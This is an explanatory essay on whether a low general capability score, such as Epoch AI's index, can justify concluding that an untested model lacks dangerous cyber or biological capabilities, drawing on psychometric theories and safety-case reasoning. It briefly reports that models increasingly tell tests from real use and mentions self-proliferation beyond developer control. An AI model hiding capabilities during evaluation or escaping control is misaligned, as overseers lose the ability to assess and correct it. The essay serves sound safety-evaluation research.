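# Inferring untested dangerous capabilities from general capability scores

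## General capability scores, dangerous capabilities and the inference between them

A general capability score is one number for an AI model's overall ability, which researchers estimate from the model's results on many separate tests. Researchers can use these scores to compare models that never took the same tests and to track how fast AI is improving. Testing a model for a dangerous skill, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon, is slow and expensive, so evaluators may be tempted to infer from a low general score that the model lacks the skill, and to skip the test.

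Developers and regulators already rely on versions of this reasoning when they decide which models need close scrutiny. Whether it is sound depends partly on statistics and partly on what a general score measures.

### From many benchmarks to one score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. GSM8K, for instance, consists of school-level arithmetic word problems, while FrontierMath contains problems that are hard even for professional mathematicians. A model's score is usually the share of tasks it gets right.

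Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that a single benchmark stays useful for only one to three years. After that, the best models all score near 100% and the benchmark no longer separates them. A benchmark also can't compare two models unless both have been tested on it.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to get round both problems. It combines 41 benchmarks, by the count in Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who applied it to 1,324 results from 179 models. At its centre is one formula:

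predicted score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope. The predicted score is 50% when capability equals difficulty. It follows an S-shaped curve, rising towards 100% as capability increases and falling towards zero as capability decreases.

A benchmark's slope determines how quickly a model's expected score rises with its general capability index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more index points on ARC-AGI, which has the steeper slope, and about 35 more on WeirdML.

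A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that together best reproduce all the results on record. As an example with invented numbers, suppose two tests both have a slope of 0.1. An older model scores 50% on the easy test, so its capability equals the test's difficulty, say 130. The older model also scores 27% on a hard test, which corresponds to a capability 10 points below the difficulty, so the hard test's difficulty is 140. A newer model takes only the hard test and scores 73%, which corresponds to a capability 10 points above the difficulty, so the newer model's capability is 150.

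The two models are now 20 points apart on one scale. The formula also predicts that the newer model should score 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 88%, on the easy test, which it never took. Inferring from a low general score that a model lacks a dangerous skill is also a prediction about something untested, but the stakes are much higher.

In the real index, Epoch AI estimates all the values at once and attaches a range of uncertainty to each model's score. It leaves out any model with fewer than four benchmark results between 10% and 90%, because results at the extremes carry little information. The scale is arbitrary, like a temperature scale. Epoch AI fixes it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150.

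The same general capability score can be high for one test and low for another, so interpreting it requires looking at results on particular tests. In Epoch AI's data, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has an index score of about 126. It got 92% on GSM8K but 1% on a mock version of a mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students. GPT-5, with an index score of 150, got 87% on the same mock competition.

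Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test because the index is meant to measure a broad ability that is useful across many tasks. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low yet be very capable in its own domain. It also publishes a separate index for cyber skills, based partly on benchmarks that the general index leaves out.

### Loadings and residuals

A single score can summarize general capability only if results on different benchmarks rise and fall together, and to a large extent they do. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that both rank the models in the same order and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and not much lower, at 0.68, for pairs from different categories.

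Statisticians describe a pattern like this with a one-factor equation:

result = loading × general factor + residual

The general capability factor is the single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the shared variation in benchmark results across models. The equation measures each result relative to the average over all models, so it needs no further constant. Each test has a loading, which measures how strongly results on that test rise with the general factor. If the loading is high, generally capable models do well on the test and weak ones do badly, while a loading near zero means that a model's general ability doesn't help predict its result. Each model also has a residual on each test, which is the difference between its actual result and the result its general score predicts.

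The ECI formula has the same structure. It sets the log-odds of the predicted score, log(score / (1 − score)), equal to a × C − a × D. The slope a corresponds to the loading, and the difficulty D only shifts the line up or down.

Residuals can be large. Falcon-180B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B have almost the same index score in Epoch AI's data (114.0 and 113.6), but Falcon-180B got 54% on GSM8K and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B got 84%. Some residuals follow a pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a software repair benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google train for different things. They also accept that a single number cannot fully capture what a model can do, but argue that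 assuming it can is simple and gives decent results.

### Dangerous capabilities, uplift and hazard thresholds

A dangerous capability is a skill that could enable severe harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine, including attacking computer systems, acquiring weapons, deceiving people, and "self-proliferation", a model's ability to escape its developer's control and keep copies of itself running. The paper covers harms on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

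Shevlane and colleagues also distinguish what a model can do from what it tends to do. A model may be able to write a working attack program and still refuse almost every request for one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that showing a system can complete a task reveals little about when it will attempt the task or how reliably it will succeed. A general capability score measures only ability, not whether a model is honest, obedient or hard to misuse. Ability still deserves separate attention, because refusals can fail. Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm if someone misused it or its own aims went wrong.

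When the concern is misuse, the relevant quantity is uplift, or how much more a person can do with the model's help than without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring uplift by dividing the performance of people with the model by the performance of people who have only ordinary tools such as web search. A ratio of 1 means the model doesn't help. If people can't do the task at all without the model, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a special alarm. They collect published trials, including one by Anthropic in which participants drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons. The ratio in that trial was 2.5 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.7 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, though the result for Sonnet 4 was not statistically significant.

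Usage of the word "uplift" varies. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, count uplift in steps, such as when a model lets a technically minded amateur operate like a junior security professional. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label because the word presupposes an improvement that the evidence does not always show.

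A hazard threshold is the level of a dangerous capability above which a model poses an unacceptable risk without safeguards. Setting that level is a matter of judgment, and developers do it differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the cyber thresholds of the large developers. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 defines its thresholds by what the model can do, such as automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, whereas Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 defines them by how much additional harm to expect. The same model can cross OpenAI's lower threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. For biology, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too thin to support any numerical threshold, which makes it hard to argue that a weak model falls below the biological threshold.

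Even a direct test of a dangerous capability is somewhat indirect. Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to build a biological weapon, so they use proxy tasks, which are safer exercises that call on similar skills. For cyber skills, these are often "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model must find a string of characters hidden inside a vulnerable system. Results also depend on elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. They add that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully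 help novices develop biological weapons.

### Two senses of "untested"

A fictional model, M, has a general capability score of 130, which is level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and so modest by the standards of late 2026. Its developer has run the usual mathematics and coding benchmarks but has not tested it for cyberattack skills or dangerous biology. Three other fictional models, P, Q and R, have undergone more tests. The results for all four fictional models are invented.

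| Model | General score | Mathematics | Coding | Known cyberattacks | Dangerous biology | New kinds of cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 120 | 25% | 14% | 5% | 8% | |
| M | 130 | 52% | 25% | | | |
| Q | 140 | 75% | 48% | 27% | 38% | |
| R | 150 | 87% | 74% | 50% | 62% | |

M has empty cells under known cyberattacks and dangerous biology. These capabilities are untested for M, meaning that valid tests exist and other models have taken them, but M has not. The cyber results of P, Q and R fit the ECI formula with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, which predicts about 12% for a model at 130. The loading of the cyber test is therefore known, but we don't know M's residual, which is how far M sits from the curve.

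The last column of the table is empty because no model has had a valid test for new kinds of cyberattack. Without results, we cannot estimate a loading. General ability might matter enormously for inventing new kinds of attack, or much less than one would expect, and we cannot tell which from the rest of the table. This case is realistic. Goemans and colleagues separate conventional cyberattacks, which experts know well enough to build tests for, from novel ones that resemble nothing seen before. They write that it may not be possible to foresee what to test for novel attacks, so they rely instead on watching for such attacks after release.

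Trials with human participants can take months, while new models appear far more often, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest forecasting. Researchers would run uplift trials on some models, fit an equation that links uplift to public benchmark scores, and use it to estimate the uplift of a new minor version from its benchmark scores alone. They would keep human trials for spot checks and for cases where the forecast crosses a preset threshold. Because fitting the equation requires trial results, the method cannot estimate a capability that has not been tested in any model. It is more cautious than relying on a single general score, because it can use different benchmarks to predict biology and cyber skills.

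A missing test result is not evidence of danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that gaps in testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a hidden dangerous capability exists.

### The inference in premises

Set out in full, the argument about M runs as follows.

1. M's general capability score is at or below some value s.
2. Models at or below s do not reach the hazard threshold. (The dependence premise.)
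3. Nothing particular to M lifts it on the hazard above what its general score predicts. (The no-exception premise.)
4. Therefore M lacks the dangerous capability.

Premise 1 can be established by measurement, with some margin of error. The dependence premise rests on how strongly the dangerous capability correlates with general capability and on where the threshold lies. The no-exception premise is about M's residual, the gap between M's actual level of the dangerous capability and the level its general score predicts.

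The argument needs premise 3 because the evidence supports premise 2 only as a rule about how models scoring at or below s usually perform. That evidence comes from other models that have taken the test, so we need a further reason to think that M is a usual case. If premise 2 covered every model at or below s without exception, it would already cover M, but nobody has evidence for so strong a claim.

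Suppose experts set the cyber threshold at R's level in the table, 50% on the test of known attacks, and take s to be 140. Q has a general score of exactly 140 and reaches only 27%, which fits the dependence premise. M's predicted result is 12%, so M would need a residual of 38 percentage points to reach the threshold. The conclusion could therefore still hold if M had a small lift, but not a very large one. The Falcon and Qwen models, whose general scores were less than half a point apart, differed by 30 points on school arithmetic. That is a different test and doesn't prove that a 38-point residual is possible on cyberattacks, but it is a reason to ask how M was trained before relying on the average. The calculation is not possible for new kinds of cyberattack.

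In AI safety, the conclusion of this inference usually serves as part of a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A safety case has to state its objective, such as keeping the yearly probability of a disaster below a given figure, and supply the arguments, the evidence for them and the conditions under which they hold.

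The simplest argument to put in a safety case is an inability argument, which is that the model is safe because it is not capable enough to cause the harm in question. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, contrast it with arguments that outside controls would stop the model and with arguments that the model can be trusted to behave well. They require that the model be incapable of causing the harm in any realistic setting, including one where nobody monitors it and it has plenty of computing power. In the standard version, a team of testers works out how someone could cause a catastrophe with the model, designs proxy tasks to match, and shows that the model fails them even after further training on those tasks.

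The argument about M relies on a general score instead of the usual failed tests. M's developer has no failed cyber test to show, before or after such training, so it must defend the dependence premise and the no-exception premise instead. The burden is on the developer because a safety case, as Buhl and colleagues describe it, starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is not.

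## The realist reading: one underlying ability that causes performance everywhere

A developer that has never tested model M for cyberattack skills needs a reason to think that M's low general score is evidence about them. The most ambitious reason is that the general capability factor represents a real property of models that causes their performance on every kind of task. On this realist reading, M does badly at mathematics and coding because it has little of this underlying ability, and it will do badly at cyberattacks for the same reason.

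The idea comes from the study of human intelligence. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a single general ability, which he called g, to explain it. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the pattern holds across many sets of tests, populations and cultures, and one dimension typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a higher figure for language models. Across 156 models and ten benchmarks, one factor accounted for 75% of the variation, with a loading above 0.76 on every benchmark.

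### The indifference of the indicator

In Spearman's theory, as Jensen (1984) summarises it, every mental test measures only g and a factor specific to that test. If that's right, the choice of tests hardly matters, because the specific factors roughly cancel out across a large enough collection, leaving g.

In *The Abilities of Man*, Spearman (1927) argued that any two tests measure a person's g equally well if they correlate equally highly with it. He called this the "indifference of the indicator". He thought that even ridiculous stunts would measure the same g as feats of logic if they met that condition.

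The realist reading makes the inference about M attractive. If mathematics and coding benchmarks measure the same ability that cyberattacks draw on, M's results on them are evidence of how well it could carry out cyberattacks, even though the benchmarks look nothing like an attack.

Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) tested part of the idea in *Just one g*. They reasoned that if g predicts a wide range of intellectual performance, the g found with one set of tests should closely match the g found with a very different set. They compared three sets of tests taken by the same people, and the three versions of g correlated at above 0.95. *Still just 1 g* (2008) reports consistent results from five sets. So the choice of tests seems to matter little, at least among tests that psychologists write to measure mental ability. Spearman's proviso about equal correlation leaves open whether a skill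 outside those tests depends on g to the same degree.

### Why the statistics invite realism

A latent variable is a quantity that researchers don't observe directly but infer from results they can observe. The capability value C in the ECI formula is one. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) argues that the usual ways of working with latent variables make little sense unless the variable stands for something real. Most of the paper's reasons also apply to capability scores.

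One reason for the realist reading is that test results can be wrong. If an intelligence test ranks John above Jane, we can use statistical theory to estimate the probability that the ranking is wrong. But it can be wrong only if there is a true order. Attaching a range of uncertainty to each model's score, as Epoch AI does, seems to presuppose a true value in the same way.

Another reason is that people often take different tests. If a score only summarized the tests behind it, each set of tests would define its own variable, and it would make no sense to say that two sets measured the same thing. The ECI puts models on one scale even when they have taken different benchmarks, which is hard to justify if each set of benchmarks measures something different.

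Borsboom and colleagues also distinguish variables that summarise their indicators from variables that explain them. Socio-economic status is the first kind. Researchers work it out from income, education and neighbourhood, and a pay rise changes a person's status, not the other way round. Psychologists usually assume that intelligence is the second kind and causes the test results. The ECI formula has this second form, because it derives a model's predicted score from its capability.

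If the ability comes first, it is natural to call it a cause. Falling barometers and rain are correlated because a drop in air pressure produces both, and the correlation vanishes once you hold the pressure fixed. A latent variable is supposed to work like the air pressure, so among models with exactly the same general ability, results on mathematics should no longer help predict results on coding.

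None of this proves that the ability exists. Borsboom and colleagues describe a demonstration in which people tossed coins and a researcher treated the outcomes as answers to test questions. The results perfectly fit a standard latent variable model, which is related to the ECI formula but simpler, even though presumably no ability affected how the coins landed.

Hood (2008), in *Latent Variable Realism in Psychometrics*, accepts only part of the argument from practice. Hood separates the claim that a latent variable exists from the claim that evidence could count for or against its existence. Choosing a model in which ability causes performance requires only the second claim, because a model is a hypothesis and people can test a hypothesis without believing it. Estimating a person's ability requires both claims, since an estimate has to be an estimate of something. Predicting how well someone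 will do on a test requires neither.

AI researchers take on similar commitments. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, points out that even a rough benchmark involves assumptions about which differences in results are meaningful and which are noise.

Hood's distinction somewhat weakens the realist case. A researcher can use someone's socio-economic score to predict an unrecorded fact about them without supposing that status exists apart from its indicators. M's developer can likewise predict a cyber result from the general score without believing in an underlying ability. Realism is worth defending here only if it supports something stronger than a prediction. Hood also says that he is describing what psychometricians assume, without judging whether the assumption is justified, and people can do useful work on a false assumption.

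### The argument from novel predictions

Philosophers of science have a well-known argument for believing in the entities that a successful theory describes. If the theory keeps correctly predicting things nobody had examined when it was built, its success would be a remarkable coincidence unless it captured something real. Borsboom and colleagues repeat a version of this argument against instrumentalists, who treat a latent variable only as a useful tool and so can't explain why it works.

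The same argument can be made about AI. Suppose researchers estimate a general score from mathematics and coding alone, then use it to predict which of two models will do better in each of ten unrelated domains. If they get all ten right, luck is a poor explanation, because someone guessing would do that only once in 1,024 attempts on average. The result would be unsurprising if a shared ability affected performance in all of these domains.

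I think most people would find this persuasive as far as it goes, but it goes less far than a safety argument needs.

Besides luck, model size could also make the predictions come true. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in a large set of benchmark results looked like a stand-in for size. The novelty of the domains matters too. Ten successes on written examinations would raise confidence about an eleventh examination much more than about finding a flaw in a live computer network. And a hazard threshold concerns how well a model will do, which is harder to predict than which of two models will do better.

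### What the causal claim means for a single model

Borsboom and colleagues defend a limited realism, in which differences in ability between people cause differences in their test results. They deny that the same statistics show Einstein's intelligence causing his answers. The statistics come from testing many people once, so they include Einstein's ability only as a fixed number, and a cause has to be able to vary along with its effects. They argue that saying Einstein would have failed an intelligence test if he had been as stupid as a fruit fly only reports that humans are more intelligent than fruit flies.

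Height affects reach in the same way whether it changes within one person or differs between people. Platform shoes would let Einstein reach a high shelf, just as a taller person could. Nobody has shown that differences in intelligence also work the same way within a person as between people.

M's predicted score of 12% on the test of known cyberattacks is the average for models with a general score of 130. If a quarter of those models scored 48% and the rest scored zero, the average would still be 12%. A causal claim about differences between models can therefore support the dependence premise, which is about models in general, but it gives little support to the no-exception premise, which is about M.

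Borsboom's *What is causal about individual differences?* discusses an objection to this limit from Weinberger, who holds that a latent variable must be a cause within individuals if it is a cause at all. AI developers can investigate causes within an individual more directly than psychologists can, because they can save copies of a model throughout its training and test each one. Doing this with P, Q and R would show whether cyber skill rises with general ability within a single model, but doing it with M would require running the test that the developer hoped to skip.

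### Four claims the realist needs

To support the dependence premise, a realist has to establish four things.

1. The general ability exists.
2. It contributes to the hazardous skill.
3. Enough of it is necessary for that skill, so that no other strength can make up for its lack.
4. The relation between the ability and the skill holds in the new domain.

Most of the philosophical literature concerns the first claim. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) say a test of an attribute is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. If the ECI's benchmarks were valid in this sense, the general ability would exist and would contribute to benchmark results, but it might not affect how well a model carries out cyberattacks.

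Height shows why the first claim doesn't entail the others. Height is real, but it doesn't help anyone read Greek. It does help people reach a high shelf, but a short person with a ladder can reach it too. In a library with no ladders, a certain height may be necessary, but we can't infer that it's necessary in another library, which may have ladders.

The third claim is the hardest to establish, and the usual statistics don't help. The one-factor equation adds the residual to the part of the result that comes from general ability, so a large enough residual can make up for any shortage. The equation that realists fit to show one ability at work thus allows exactly the compensation that the third claim rules out. If general ability were strictly necessary, the relation would look more like this:

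skill = the smaller of (general ability, specialist knowledge)

Under this rule, extra specialist knowledge does not help a model whose general ability is too low. A good fit to the additive equation is not evidence for the second rule.

A realist who did establish the third claim would not need the no-exception premise. If no model with a general score of 140 or less could reach the cyber threshold, whatever its other strengths, then M couldn't reach it either, even with special training.

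M's developer can show that P, Q and R ranked in the same order on known cyberattacks as on general scores. This fits the second claim, but three results can't separate the effect of general ability from the effect of anything else that improved alongside it. They provide almost no evidence about the third claim. To support it, the developer would need models with low general scores that still failed the test after intensive cyber training. The fourth claim is fairly safe for ordinary attacks of the kind the test covers. There are no results for new kinds of cyberattack, so for those, only argument supports the second, third and fourth claims.

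Even the measurement of M's ability is uncertain. Ho and colleagues caution that benchmarks often lack realism and that results depend on details such as the prompt and the amount of computing power. M may therefore have more of the ability than its score of 130 suggests.

### The unknown loading

The main objection to the realist case is compatible with the general ability being real. If no model has been tested on a capability, nobody knows its loading, which is how strongly it depends on the general ability, so nobody knows how much a low general score should reassure us.

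Even if the general ability is real, M's predicted result on a new test under the ECI formula depends on that test's difficulty and slope. Suppose someone builds a valid test for new kinds of cyberattack, with the threshold at 50%. If it has the same difficulty and slope as the test of known attacks (150 and 0.1), M would again need a lift of 38 percentage points to reach the threshold. If the difficulty is still 150 but the slope is only 0.02, M's predicted result is 40%, and a lift of 10 points would be enough. If the slope is 0.1 but the difficulty is 130, M's predicted result is 50%, so an ordinary model at M's level would already be at the threshold.

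Spearman wrote that the best measure of how much g an ability involves is its correlation with g. He didn't think people could guess these loadings, and the figures he collected show why. A test of finding opposites correlated with g at 0.89, after a correction for random error, in a study he ran with colleagues, but at 0.71 in a study by Carey and 0.37 in one by Webb. In Carey's study, a test of distinguishing slightly different metronome speeds correlated with g at only 0.32. Spearman attributed this low figure to the test's monotony, but only after he had seen the result.

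The realist's best reply is to break the untested task into the skills it requires. Nobody has measured how well models invent new kinds of cyberattack, but doing so presumably takes coding and planning, just as designing a biological weapon takes scientific reasoning. Researchers have measured how strongly general ability relates to performance on tests of those skills. If the dangerous task consists of them, its loading on general ability should also be high.

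Spearman gave an early version of this reply to a critic named Green, who had suggested that about a tenth of people go on to "universes of activity" that ordinary tests don't reach. Spearman answered that "no man ever enters into a new universe", because all thinking works on experience by finding relations and applying them. An exceptional person might do this with more refinement and complexity, but that would take more g, not a different ability.

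Task analysis can sometimes justify a confident conclusion. If an attack requires a long working program and a model can't write even a short one, the model can't carry out the attack alone. But the evidence for this is the model's coding result, and the general score adds little. M got 25% on the coding benchmark, which is weak but well above zero, so an analyst would have to determine how much coding ability the attack requires.

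It is also easy to be wrong about what makes a task demanding, because a plausible account can fail when carefully tested. Spearman describes an experiment in which Stockton compared tests that used words and symbols with tests that used pictures and shapes. Among 222 children, the verbal and symbolic tests correlated with a standard intelligence test at 0.53 to 0.75, and the others at only 0.29 to 0.46. These results suggested that intelligence is mainly the ability to handle abstract symbols, but the difference nearly disappeared when Davey gave 243 children verbal and picture tests that matched in form. Measured against a verbal standard, the average correlations were 0.34 for the verbal tests and 0.32 for the picture tests.

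Misuse is also harder to assess this way because the model doesn't work alone. An attack may need planning, but a human attacker can do the planning and use the model only for the part they can't do. So even if a task requires general ability, the model doesn't necessarily have to supply it.

Finally, there may be more than one way to do the task. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) discusses desert ants, which find their way home across featureless ground by tracking the distance and direction they travel. Someone who reasoned that finding a route requires planning, and that ants are poor planners, would wrongly conclude that ants get lost. Similarly, a model might reach a dangerous result by a method that a human expert wouldn't think to include in the analysis.

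Task analysis therefore makes the second claim plausible for many dangerous skills, and it can support the third when a model is very weak at something the skill requires. But it doesn't provide a loading or a difficulty, and without those we can't tell whether a score of 130 is low enough.

### How AI researchers divide

Oldenburg and colleagues use the ants to illustrate a wider disagreement among AI researchers about intelligence, which they describe as a spectrum. At one end, realists hold that intelligence is a single universal process that science can discover, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. At the other end, pluralists hold that there are many kinds of intelligence, each tied to its own setting, and that ranking unlike systems on one scale is impossible or meaningless. Oldenburg and colleagues base this spectrum on published arguments and research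 choices, not on a survey, so it doesn't show how many researchers hold each view.

When larger models improve on many tasks at once, realists see progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see models getting better at particular benchmarks. Realists also tend to treat a model's failures as engineering problems that more training could solve, and pluralists to treat them as signs that the model works in a fundamentally different way from a human mind.

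Realism, as Oldenburg and colleagues describe it, holds both that intelligence is real and that there is only one kind, so it is stronger than the claim that the general capability factor stands for something real. They acknowledge that someone could hold one of these views without the other. For example, someone might believe in several real abilities, each of which causes performance in its own area. M could then be low on the ability that most benchmarks measure and high on another that matters for cyberattacks, and a single score would hide the difference.

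Researchers can also mix the positions. Oldenburg and colleagues give the example of someone who believes that intelligence is one universal process but still uses separate tests for each domain, because no universal measure is feasible yet. Such a realist would still want M to take the cyber test.

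## Other explanations of why benchmark scores rise together

Realists and their critics agree that benchmark scores rise together. They disagree about why.

The best-known study to treat the pattern as psychologists would is Ilić and Gignac's, from 2024. As Kearns recounts, they began with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and cut them to 591, mainly by removing near-duplicates. They tried to group the tests by abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, such as fluid reasoning and domain knowledge, but couldn't get an acceptable fit. The fit was acceptable when they used a general factor, on which every test loaded (0.81 on average), and a smaller factor for reading, writing and knowledge. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, they preferred to call the general factor achievement rather than intelligence, because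 it looked more like acquired knowledge than skill at unfamiliar problems.

Their caution was sensible, because a factor describes correlations, and very different causes can produce the same correlations. If one of those other causes produced them, M's low score may be much weaker evidence about its cyberattack capability than the realist supposes.

### Overlapping small abilities

The oldest alternative to Spearman's theory comes from the psychologist Godfrey Thomson. He proposed that each test draws on many small abilities, and that two tests correlate because they share some of them. No single ability has to be involved in every test.

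Take six small abilities that vary independently from model to model, and three tests that each add up four of them.

| Test | Small abilities it draws on |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Coding | 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Science | 5, 6, 1, 2 |

If the small abilities all vary by the same amount, the correlation between two tests is

correlation = shared abilities / √(abilities in first test × abilities in second test)

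Each test here draws on four abilities and shares two of them with each other test, so every correlation is 2/√(4 × 4), or 0.5. A one-factor model reproduces these correlations exactly, even though none of the six abilities appears in all three tests. The model's loading on each test is √0.5, or about 0.71, so the product of any two loadings is 0.5.

A cyber test that draws on abilities 1, 3, 5 and 7 would share two abilities with each of the other tests and also have a loading of 0.71. One that draws on 7, 8, 9 and 10 would share none with them, so a low general score would be no evidence about cyber skill. The results in mathematics, coding and science would be the same in both cases. Spearman's indifference of the indicator doesn't resolve this, because it applies only to tests whose correlation with g we already know.

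Spearman had argued that a regular pattern in the correlations between tests showed that a general factor was present. Thomson (1916) disputed this in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, using ten imaginary tests that drew on 145 dice. Of these dice, 109 counted towards one test each, and the other 36 counted towards two to five tests each. One pair of tests used 20 and 21 dice and had five in common, so their expected correlation was 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.24. Thomson and his students threw all the dice 36 times to simulate testing a class of 36 boys.

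The scores passed Spearman's check for a general factor, although Thomson had deliberately left one out. He calculated that nobody could begin to distinguish his arrangement from one with a real general factor without testing more than a thousand people. He also warned readers not to conclude that general ability is a fiction, because the correlations didn't settle whether it exists. Collecting more correlations won't settle it either, because a model like Thomson's can match those of a factor model as closely as anyone likes (*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, 2010).

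In his later work, Thomson supposed that each test draws its small abilities, or "bonds", at random from one large pool. According to *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025), if one test uses a share p of the pool and another uses a share q, their expected correlation is √(p × q), so each test's loading is the square root of its share. A test that uses 64% of the pool has a loading of 0.8, and one that uses 4% has a loading of 0.2. On this version, a low general score would be fairly good evidence that a model can't plan and carry out a whole cyberattack, which presumably takes many abilities, but poor evidence that it can't spot one particular kind of software flaw.

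Tredoux objects that a bond able to contribute to any test is itself a piece of general ability, so Thomson has only divided Spearman's g into parts. The objection seems fair against the random version of Thomson's model, but it fails against the dice, because no die counted towards more than half the tests. In any case, M's developer needs to know whether cyberattacks draw on the same abilities as mathematics and coding, and calling those abilities "general" doesn't answer that question.

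Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck objected, on more empirical grounds, that some very narrow tests of people load highly on g. van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, report this objection but doubt that the findings behind it are robust. There is some evidence that particular tests of AI models overlap. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found one general factor across a set of leaderboard benchmarks, but also correlations that the factor didn't explain. For example, results on GSM8K had an extra positive correlation with results on MMLU, a broad knowledge test that includes questions on science and mathematics.

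### Abilities that strengthen one another

Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, propose that separate abilities become correlated because each helps the others grow, whereas Thomson's small abilities are unrelated to each other. They call this mutualism and compare it to the ecology of lakes. Lakes with cleaner water may also have more plants and more kinds of fish, because clean water helps plants, plants help fish, and so on. A biologist wouldn't assume that a single "lake factor" causes all three. In people, better short-term memory makes it easier to develop good thinking strategies, and those strategies make short-term memory more efficient.

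Their equation for the growth of ability i is

growth of xᵢ = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ × (sum over other abilities j of Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the current level of the ability, aᵢ sets how fast it grows, and Kᵢ is the level it would reach on its own. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. The first term makes the ability grow and then level off. The second adds the help from other abilities. When growth stops, the equation reduces to

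xᵢ = Kᵢ + (sum over other abilities j of Mᵢⱼxⱼ)

Suppose there are only two abilities, reasoning and vocabulary, and each helps the other with a strength of 0.5. Ann's limit is 4 for both, and she ends up at 8 for both, because 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 8. Ben's limit is also 4 for vocabulary but 10 for reasoning, and he ends up at 12 for vocabulary and 16 for reasoning. Ben's vocabulary is better than Ann's only because his stronger reasoning helped it more. Across many people, the two abilities will correlate even if their limits don't.

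Correlations can't distinguish mutualism from Spearman's explanation either. Van der Maas and colleagues point out in the 2017 paper that if every ability helps every other equally, the mutualism model implies exactly the same variances and correlations as a single factor with equal loadings.

Following the same people over time can distinguish mutualism from the general-factor account. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (2017) reports on 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who began with better vocabulary gained more in reasoning, and vice versa. Mutualism predicts this pattern and fit the data better than the general-factor account. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same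 pattern in 227 children aged six to eight. Their simulations showed that data of this kind could have favoured the rival accounts if those had been true.

These studies are about people, so mutualism in AI models would need separate evidence. It would mean, for instance, that learning to code helps a model learn mathematics, and vice versa. If cyber skill and other abilities helped each other in this way, special training in cyber skill would also raise the general score somewhat. Ben's higher limit for reasoning put his reasoning 8 points above Ann's and also put his vocabulary 4 points above hers. But an improvement in one ability takes time to improve the others. If M's developer added a short course of cyber training after ordinary training, M's cyber skill could jump before its mathematics and coding had caught up. A hazardous capability with few links to other abilities would barely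 change the general score.

### Developers who improve everything at once

The correlations might also come from the way companies build models. Burnham argues this in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, starting from the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combined 39 benchmarks at the time.

Burnham used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then the next best sum uncorrelated with the first, and so on. He kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. He estimated missing scores from the most similar entries, which may make the data look a little more uniform than they are.

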